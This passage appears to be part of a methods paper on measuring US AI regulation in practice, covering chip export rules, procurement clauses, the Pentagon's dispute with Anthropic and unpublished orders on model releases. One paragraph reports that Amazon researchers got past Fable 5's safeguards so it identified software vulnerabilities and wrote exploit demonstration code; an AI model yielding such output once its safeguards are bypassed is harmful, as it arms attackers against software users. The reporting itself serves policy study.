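BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The revision is a good test of a codebook because it loosens a control while adding many conditions. The table gives codes for the revision's legal text.

| Field | Entry for the H200 rule |
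|---|---|
| In force from | January 15, 2026 |
| Item | Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| Destination | Users in China or Macau |
| Route | Exports from the United States only; shipments from other countries keep the presumption of denial |
| License | Still needed |
| Review policy | From presumption of denial to case by case |
| Volume limit | Total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to US customers for the same chip |
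| US supply | Exports may not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers |
| Buyer conditions | No military use; customer screening; physical security; a list of certain remote users |
| Testing | An independent US lab must check every shipment before export |
| If the certification is missing | Presumption of denial |
| Direction | Loosens |

The thresholds are upper limits, whereas most chip controls apply above a threshold. The H200 is well within them, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 against a limit of 21,000. A program that recorded 21,000 as the new control threshold would wrongly show that BIS had stopped requiring licenses for chips below it.

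The volume limit depends on US sales. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to US customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau, and the limit would rise as US sales grew. The coder therefore has to record the formula rather than a fixed quota.

The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and protects the chips. The exporter must also give BIS a list of any remote users of the chips who are located in, or have parent companies in, any of eight destinations, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, its users need BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license. A coder who recorded only the chip thresholds would miss this last condition, which controls models through a rule about chips.

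The testing lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each shipment. BIS may withdraw a lab's qualification at any time and for any reason by letter to an exporter. Every exporter that uses the lab then loses access to case-by-case review until it notifies BIS of a new one. BIS could therefore tighten the rule without publishing anything, and the Federal Register would still show case-by-case review.

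According to the summary, a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. The amended regulations don't repeat this condition, though they call for the number of chips already shipped to US customers. A coder should record the condition with its source, because BIS can still apply it at its discretion.

BIS expects the change to bring 100 more license applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. It estimates that the extra paperwork will take 28.3 hours, though its own estimate of 29.7 minutes per application would give 49.5 hours. Either total is far less than the work of testing shipments and documenting the buyer's security. BIS adds only a "minimal" increase for reporting the lab results.

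The national security exemption in the ten-for-one order can also keep a loosening of controls from counting as deregulation. BIS applies it to the H200 rule, which loosened one of the most closely watched controls on AI.

A full-text search for "artificial intelligence" finds the H200 rule only because BIS uses the phrase once, in a reference to US leadership in the field in its introductory explanation. The title uses only "advanced computing commodities", and the amended regulations use that term and "AI commodities", so a search for the phrase in titles or in the Code of Federal Regulations would miss the rule.

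Searches for "artificial intelligence" became less reliable after September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the federal government now prefers "super intelligence", or "SI", in official documents. BIS followed the order in its November rule. A search for the old phrase would still find that rule, because the phrase appears in a footnote about the change and in the full name of the Diffusion Rule. Later rules may contain neither. For documents published from September 29 on, researchers also need to search for "super intelligence". Adding "SI" would bring in many documents about units of measurement, because it is also the abbreviation for the metric system.

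### Remote computing and model weights

Controls on shipments don't cover every way of using a chip. In a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centers could therefore rent remote access to advanced chips to users in countries where shipping the chips would require a license.

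The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. BIS adds up the chips of data centers that work as one network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing them among several linked buildings. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after buying the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products.

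A dataset of export controls needs a field that records whether each control covers shipment, remote use or both. Without it, the dataset would show Chinese companies as equally restricted before and after November 2026. The starting date is also open to dispute, because the rule makes claims, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers.

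The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. Compared with the regulations as they stood on paper the day before, it loosens controls for many countries and keeps a requirement for these five, but compared with what BIS had been enforcing, it tightens controls for all five. Coders therefore have to specify which baseline they used when they record the direction of a change, and a measure of regulation in practice needs to use what BIS had been enforcing.

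Export controls on model weights are more recent. The Diffusion Rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the private weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS never enforced the requirement and removed the entry in November 2026. A tracker of published rules would show a US export control on model weights for 22 months, even though no company needed a license under it during that time. The government can still restrict a model without a list entry, for instance by writing to its developer, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

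### What licensing data would add

The rules show which exports need permission but not how often BIS gives it. Two governments with identical rules could restrict exports very differently if one approved 90 percent of applications within a month and the other left most of them unanswered. To measure this, a researcher would need to know, for each application, the date, the chip, the quantity and value, the buyer's country, the decision and its date, and any conditions.

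BIS can approve an application, deny it, or return it without action, for example because it is incomplete. The approval rate therefore depends heavily on which applications are counted. If companies file 100 applications and BIS approves 40, denies 10, returns 20 and leaves 30 pending, the approval rate is 80 percent among those approved or denied, 57 percent if returned applications are included, and 40 percent among all applications. Researchers should publish all four counts rather than one rate.

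A long delay can have the same effect as a denial. An executive order from 1995 gives the agencies 90 days to decide an application or send it to the president, but some time doesn't count, such as when BIS is waiting for more information. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications had stalled. A median waiting time based only on finished cases would understate such a backlog, because the slowest cases would still be pending. A better measure is the share of applications still undecided after 90 days.

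The number of license applications doesn't show whether controls are getting tighter. BIS expected more applications after the H200 rule, which gave exporters a better chance of approval, but it could also expect more after the remote access rule, which requires licenses for transactions that needed none before. A high approval rate can also accompany a very strict policy, because under a presumption of denial companies may apply only when they have a special reason to expect success.

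BIS publishes aggregate figures, such as yearly totals and average processing times, but these mix chips with every other product it controls. Congress can obtain the confidential records of individual applications, and occasionally releases some. In October 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that, over about five months, BIS had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei, a Chinese company on its blacklist. A coder who had read only the blacklist would have treated those sales as blocked. A 2025 law requires yearly reports to Congress on applications to sell to blacklisted companies in embargoed countries, but the details of individual applications remain confidential.

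Approved licenses also do not always lead to sales. In August 2025, Nvidia told investors that it had received licenses for some H20 sales to China but had not yet shipped any chips under them. It also reported that officials expected a share of the revenue, a condition that appeared in no published rule. Researchers therefore need company sales figures as well as license counts.

The most recent figures suggest that the H200 rule has had little effect on Nvidia's expected sales. On November 17, 2026, ten months after BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the company's forecast for the next quarter, $130 billion in total, assumed no revenue from data center computing in China. BIS may have approved few licenses, the conditions may have been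 too costly, the Chinese government may have discouraged purchases, or Nvidia may have left out sales it couldn't predict. Only the first two explanations would be evidence about US regulation, and distinguishing them from the others would require the confidential licensing records.

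## Measuring the terms on which governments buy AI

Unlike export controls, which apply to every company that ships a covered product, purchasing terms apply only to companies that sell to the government, directly or through another firm. They still belong in a measure of regulation in practice, because agencies can use them to impose duties that no statute contains, and because many AI developers sell agencies the same model they sell to everyone else. Measuring them requires knowing what a contract clause requires and how much of a company's business falls under it.

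### How a condition reaches a developer

In the United States, purchasing terms for AI often start with the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB can instruct agencies but not companies, so its conditions reach companies through agencies' contracts. Suppose OMB tells agencies to buy chatbots only from vendors that disclose how often their models make factual errors. Each agency would change its purchasing policy, and its contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, would add a disclosure clause to new contracts. If the vendor is a reseller, it would have to get the error rates from the chatbot's developer, which may never have dealt with the government.

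*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls these memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into working procedures. Companies face consequences only once the requirements are written into a contract clause, so a dataset that covers only the memos will show a duty on agencies and none on companies. In AGORA's record of OMB's purchasing memo, *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, staff mark the memo as applying primarily to the government.

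A clause in a government contract can also affect what a developer sells to other customers. A developer can meet a requirement to store government data separately without changing anything for those customers. But if a clause requires the model to answer political questions differently, the developer has to train and test a separate federal version, change the model for everyone, or give up the sale. For a developer with one main model, the terms of a fairly small contract can therefore act like a rule for its whole business.

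### The memoranda and the draft clause

On April 3, 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers agencies' own use. According to the National Law Review, agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and stop using "high-impact" AI that fails to meet minimum requirements, such as human oversight. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchasing. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes requirements for each stage of a purchase, from market research to closing out the contract, including protections against dependence on one vendor. The OECD.AI database's entry for M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*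 (2026), dates from May 6, 2026, thirteen months after the memo.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB implemented the order in December through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04. Vendors seeking contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*.

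Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, and that the memo exempts models a contractor uses only incidentally for administrative work. Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If weak scrutiny leaves most older contracts without the new terms, the share of sales that carries them will start small and grow as agencies replace those contracts.

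The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. Its Multiple Award Schedule is the government's largest commercial marketplace (Foundation for American Innovation, *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*), so one standard clause there could reach vendors across the government. GSA published a draft clause on March 6, 2026, five days before OMB's deadline. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require contracting officers to insert the clause in solicitations and contracts for AI. The draft takes its definition of "American AI Systems" from M-25-22, so a researcher can trace the term from the memo to the clause.

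The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) counted six core obligations in the March draft, including disclosure of the AI systems a contractor uses to do the work, and noted that GSA could add the clause to existing contracts. The clause would override vendors' own commercial terms on AI (Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026)). Sheppard Mullin warned in *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) that it could reach subcontractors and "service providers". GSA released the draft through the comment process for its schedule instead of ordinary rulemaking.

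GSA then put off the clause to a later update of the schedule and extended the comment period to April 3 (GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026)). The revised version dates from June 17, and its new title covers only data within large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026)). The revision pulls back from the March draft's license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", and GSA would have to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)). It would still impose substantial duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development (Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding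 of Data* (2026)). The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

| Document | Issued | Who has the duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on AI use | April 3, 2025 | Agencies | In force |
| M-25-22, on AI purchasing | April 3, 2025 | Agencies | In force |
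| Executive Order 14319 | July 23, 2025 | Agencies | In force |
| M-26-04, on unbiased AI | December 11, 2025 | Agencies, which pass terms on to vendors | In force since March 11, 2026 |
| GSA clause, first draft | March 6, 2026 | Vendors | Replaced in June |
| GSA clause, revised draft | June 17, 2026 | Vendors | Proposal as of August 3, 2026 |

According to Digital Policy Alert, M-26-04 will lapse on December 11, 2027 unless OMB renews it, so its record needs an end date from the start. In August 2026, a coder would have found four documents in force that gave duties to agencies, and one clause, not yet in force, that would bind vendors. Any terms that already bound vendors were in individual agencies' own clauses.

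### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms of use barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026), the department asked the company to replace these restrictions with wording that allowed "all lawful uses".

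Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology drawn from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for the two purposes the company had ruled out. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security (Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

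The department could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels, but, as the blog Notice & Comment points out, it used a law that agencies rarely invoke. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), the department made separate designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

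| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Blocked on March 26, 2026 | Left in place on April 8, 2026 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Next step | The government had appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

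The California judge found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI use. In Washington, the majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing tasks the department considered authorized. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports both rulings and notes that the second lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. The California court never required the department to buy from Anthropic, and its March order (Lin, 2026) left the department free to move to other AI providers by lawful means. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full Washington court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed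 panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was a separate action under export law.

The reach of the designation is hard to code in a dataset. The February ban covered all business between Anthropic and defense contractors. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers later told the California court that the designation under the first statute would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a specific defense job, and that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Suppose defense contractors spend $200 million a year on Claude, including $15 million through formal subcontracts for defense work. The ban as announced would affect all $200 million, while the designation as described in court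 would affect $15 million. The dataset should include both figures, each with its date.

The dates need care here as well. One determination carried the date March 3, but Anthropic received it on March 19.

### Multiplying duties by sales

A simple score combines the text of a clause with the amount of business it affects:

clause score = duties in the clause × (sales that carry the clause / total sales)

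The coder counts duties using the codebook described earlier. If a company's contracts have different clauses, the coder scores each clause and adds the results. The score is the average number of duties attached to each dollar of the company's sales.

The table applies the formula to an invented clause with 12 duties and three invented companies.

| Company | Total sales | Sales carrying the clause | Share | Score |
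|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $4 billion | $80 million | 2% | 0.24 |
| Federal software contractor | $200 million | $150 million | 75% | 9.0 |
| Developer that doesn't sell to agencies | $1 billion | $0 | 0% | 0 |

The AI developer has $60 million in direct sales to agencies and $20 million in sales through the software contractor, which passes the clause on to the developer. If award records named only the contractor, the developer's score would leave out that $20 million and fall to 0.18.

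To score all three companies together, the researcher has to count the $20 million only once, although it appears in both the developer's revenue and the contractor's. That leaves $210 million of $5.18 billion carrying the clause, or about 4 percent, which gives a score of 0.49.

Now suppose three of the 12 duties concern how the model behaves, and the developer sells one version to everyone. Those three duties then affect all its sales, while the other nine affect 2 percent. The score becomes 3 × 1 + 9 × 0.02 = 3.18, more than 13 times the original figure. Researchers should publish both numbers, because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer keeps a separate federal version. They also need to record which duties change the product and which only add paperwork or special handling.

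Like RegData's word counts, the score gives a trivial duty the same weight as a strict one. Weighting duties differently could correct this, but choosing the weights requires further judgments.

### Contract data and its limits

Researchers can find the duties in solicitations, the published requests for bids, which usually contain or cite the clauses. Award records in the Federal Procurement Data System and on USAspending, the government's public spending website, list the vendor, agency, amount and a short description. The inventories required by M-25-21 can reveal AI products that the award records don't identify, and companies' financial reports give their total sales.

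A vendor that dislikes the terms can decline to sell, which lowers the score even though the terms have become stricter. If the government raises the number of duties in the invented clause from 12 to 20 and the developer leaves the federal market, the score drops from 0.24 to zero. To avoid this, researchers can use the developer's share of sales from the year before the change, which gives 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, and record the departure separately.

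Being able to refuse a contract limits how much its clauses can constrain a company, but only if the company loses no more than the sale by refusing. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A dataset should therefore record what happens to a company that refuses, whether it loses one contract or is excluded from a wider market.

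Contracts are often confidential, so researchers may have to infer which ones contain a clause. This would be easier if GSA adopted a rule like the one in its March draft, because contracting officers would have to insert the clause in AI contracts. Even then, researchers should request a sample of contracts under the Freedom of Information Act to check that officers did so. Negotiated terms are harder to infer, and classified contracts don't appear in public records, so it is best to report a range. If a researcher has seen the clause in contracts worth $30 million to the developer, and agency policies imply that it covers $80 million worth, the score lies between 0.09 and 0.24.

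Many AI contracts aren't labeled as such. An agency might describe a chatbot purchase as "customer service software". To find AI contracts for the AI Index, Stanford HAI staff compiled a dictionary of AI terms, expanded it with a program that finds words used in similar ways, and reviewed the additions by hand. They then searched award descriptions for these terms and used language models to estimate how likely each match was to concern AI. Staff read every match with a relevance score below 20 percent, along with all high-value tenders. This method would still miss the chatbot, because it can't find contracts whose descriptions contain none of the terms.

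Agencies have also increasingly added AI work to contracts they awarded years earlier. Stanford HAI therefore counts only money committed after AI first appears in an award. If an agency spent $50 million on a software contract from 2019, then added an AI assistant in 2024 and spent another $5 million, the method counts at most that $5 million. Some of it may still pay for ordinary software.

Using this method, Stanford HAI estimates that the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI from 2013 to 2024. Grants make up $15.9 billion of this, which the score should exclude because grants aren't purchases. Ordinary contracts account for $3.9 billion. The remaining $650 million went through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most of the usual purchasing rules, so a researcher can't assume they contain a standard clause.

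Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, used a simpler search for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in contract descriptions. They found 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, with $7.2 billion obligated (committed so far) and a potential value of $91.8 billion. Potential value includes orders the government may never place, so a score based on it could be nearly 13 times too high. It also gives more weight to the Defense Department, which accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value in their data but 73 percent of the contract and "other transaction" spending in Stanford HAI's. Their contract counts also need checking, because they report 657 Defense Department contracts for their 2024 study but say that study's dataset contained 489 contracts from all agencies.

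The official records also have gaps. Stanford HAI cites a GAO finding that 49 agencies did not report to USAspending, which left out more than $5 billion in spending for fiscal year 2022.

### Model clauses in the European Union

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contract clauses for AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Because the clauses are voluntary, a researcher has to check each EU tender to see whether it includes them. With a mandatory GSA clause, the researcher could infer this from the type of product.

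Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's procurement journal, makes this possible for large purchases because EU law requires agencies to publish tenders above certain values there. Some countries also publish smaller ones, so a country could seem to use the clauses more often only because it publishes more tenders. The amounts are less reliable than in US records. Stanford HAI notes that long-term European agreements typically report the maximum a buyer may spend, not what it has spent. Buyers may never spend that much, so a clause score based on these figures would usually be too high for companies that sell through such agreements. Stanford HAI's total of about $3.7 billion for 2013 to 2024 also includes $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, which has left the EU.

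## Orders and deals that are never published as rules

A company that dislikes the terms of a government contract can usually give up the sale. But in June 2026, the US government restricted who could use two companies' newest commercial models, without publishing a rule for either restriction. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to two of its models, and White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The same month, the president signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary.

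### From a 90-day review to a private framework

In May 2026, the White House was preparing an executive order on government review of advanced AI models before their release. One draft gave the government 90 days, according to a CNN report relayed by New Kerala in *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). President Trump postponed the signing, planned for May 21, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, attributes the delay to concern that the order could hurt American competitiveness.

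On June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, cut the review to a maximum of 30 days. Developers can voluntarily submit their most capable models for this review before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. One clause states that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but it doesn't remove powers they have under other laws.

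The details of the review went into a separate framework, which officials finished in August. The White House does not plan to publish it, and only participating companies can see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on accounts from people who attended or heard about the meetings, that the framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it clearly defines neither term. During the review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding which developers get a head start.

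Records requests have not filled the gap. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A dataset should therefore have three entries for this plan: a draft the president never signed, a published order and an unpublished framework. A coder who treated the May press reports as policy would have recorded a 90-day review that never existed.

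### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce had used this kind of letter to restrict particular chips.

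The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

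Commerce cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these powers novel. BIS had never treated a model itself as a controlled item, and had long advised that remote access to software was not an export. It had also never used a provision about particular countries to restrict all foreign persons worldwide.

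The main legal question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting anything. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering prompts is probably not a release, because users never see the model's weights or source code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The essay responds that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the letter.

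The government gave its reasons only after sending the letter. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Two days after the letter, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to Commerce's AI testing center (S&P Global, 2026). He also said BIS had not needed the interagency review that a license application requires.

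Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of leading models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts it.

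Commerce lifted the control in two steps. A second letter, on June 26, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter, on June 30, removed the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

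In the June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to certain steps, including proactive work on security, according to DW, which relied on a copy seen by Reuters. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic commits to giving the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, reporting serious bypasses quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping develop a voluntary industry standard. The company also trained a filter that, in over 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported, but the filter also flags more harmless coding requests.

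### The managed launch of GPT-5.6

In early June, OpenAI said it would comply with the new executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Later that month, two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

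OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that the government had to approve customers before they got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI cooperated but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

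After more testing by Commerce's AI center, OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

### Revenue shares on chip sales

The government has also asked companies for money in connection with export licenses. In August 2025, President Trump said he had negotiated a 15 percent share of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China, after first asking for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more. In December, the president announced a 25 percent share for the more powerful H200.

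The form of such a payment matters because the Constitution bars taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for license applications. In January 2026, the president imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, exempting chips that stay for domestic uses such as American data centers. The H200 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country, which subjects them to the tariff. A researcher looking for a revenue-share rule would find none, because the published measure is a tariff.

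### Orders, agreements and pressure

The June events differ in what a company risked by refusing. A government action is an order if refusal brings a legal penalty, and an agreement if the company makes a commitment to the government. It is pressure if the government asks for something and refusal brings no legal penalty, but the company has reason to fear other consequences. The table applies these definitions to the events.

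| Event | Type | Legal basis | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order | Export Control Reform Act; section 744.22(b) | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 |
| Anthropic's commitments | Agreement, made under an order | None known | June 30, 2026 | None stated |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Pressure, disputed | None claimed | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 |
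| Review under the August framework | Agreement | Executive Order 14409 | August 2026 | None known |
| Share of H20 revenue | Agreement, according to the president | None published | August 2025 | Not known |

The GPT-5.6 launch is the hardest to classify. The White House calls the testing voluntary, and OpenAI had promised to cooperate before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, so the letter can't fully explain OpenAI's behavior. But OpenAI accepted limits it had not expected, two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. "Pressure" is therefore a reasonable code, but the dataset should include the White House's denial so that other researchers can run the analysis without this event.

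### Turning events into data

Researchers should record each event's target, type, legal basis, start date, end date and sources. The sources are company statements, securities filings, leaked letters and press reports, which have different weaknesses. Companies write securities filings the most carefully, but Anthropic and OpenAI were private at the time and did not have to file them. Anthropic's statement described an order to suspend access for foreigners, whereas the leaked letter shows that it was a license requirement, which in principle allowed Anthropic to apply for permission. Researchers should code the legal terms from the letter and the practical effect, a worldwide shutdown, from the company's statement.

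Even official letters can contain errors. A June 18 letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), cites title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers aviation and space, instead of title 15. A coder who copied that citation would file the event under the wrong area of law.

The length of the restriction depends on whose access the researcher measures. The license requirement lasted 18 days, while the public went without Fable 5 for 19. Approved organizations could get Mythos 5 back after 14 days, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners when the requirement ended. A dataset should have one row for each combination of model and user group, with a shared event number so that researchers count the case as one order.

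The dataset should record each stated reason, who gave it, and when, rather than treat it as the cause. For the Anthropic letter, the entries would be "none" for June 12, "recklessness" for June 14, and "evaluation of risks" for the July hearing.

### Estimating how many events are missing

Some orders never become public. Researchers can estimate how many with capture and recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish. They net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake. For government orders, two independent lists take the place of the two batches:

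estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) / events on both lists

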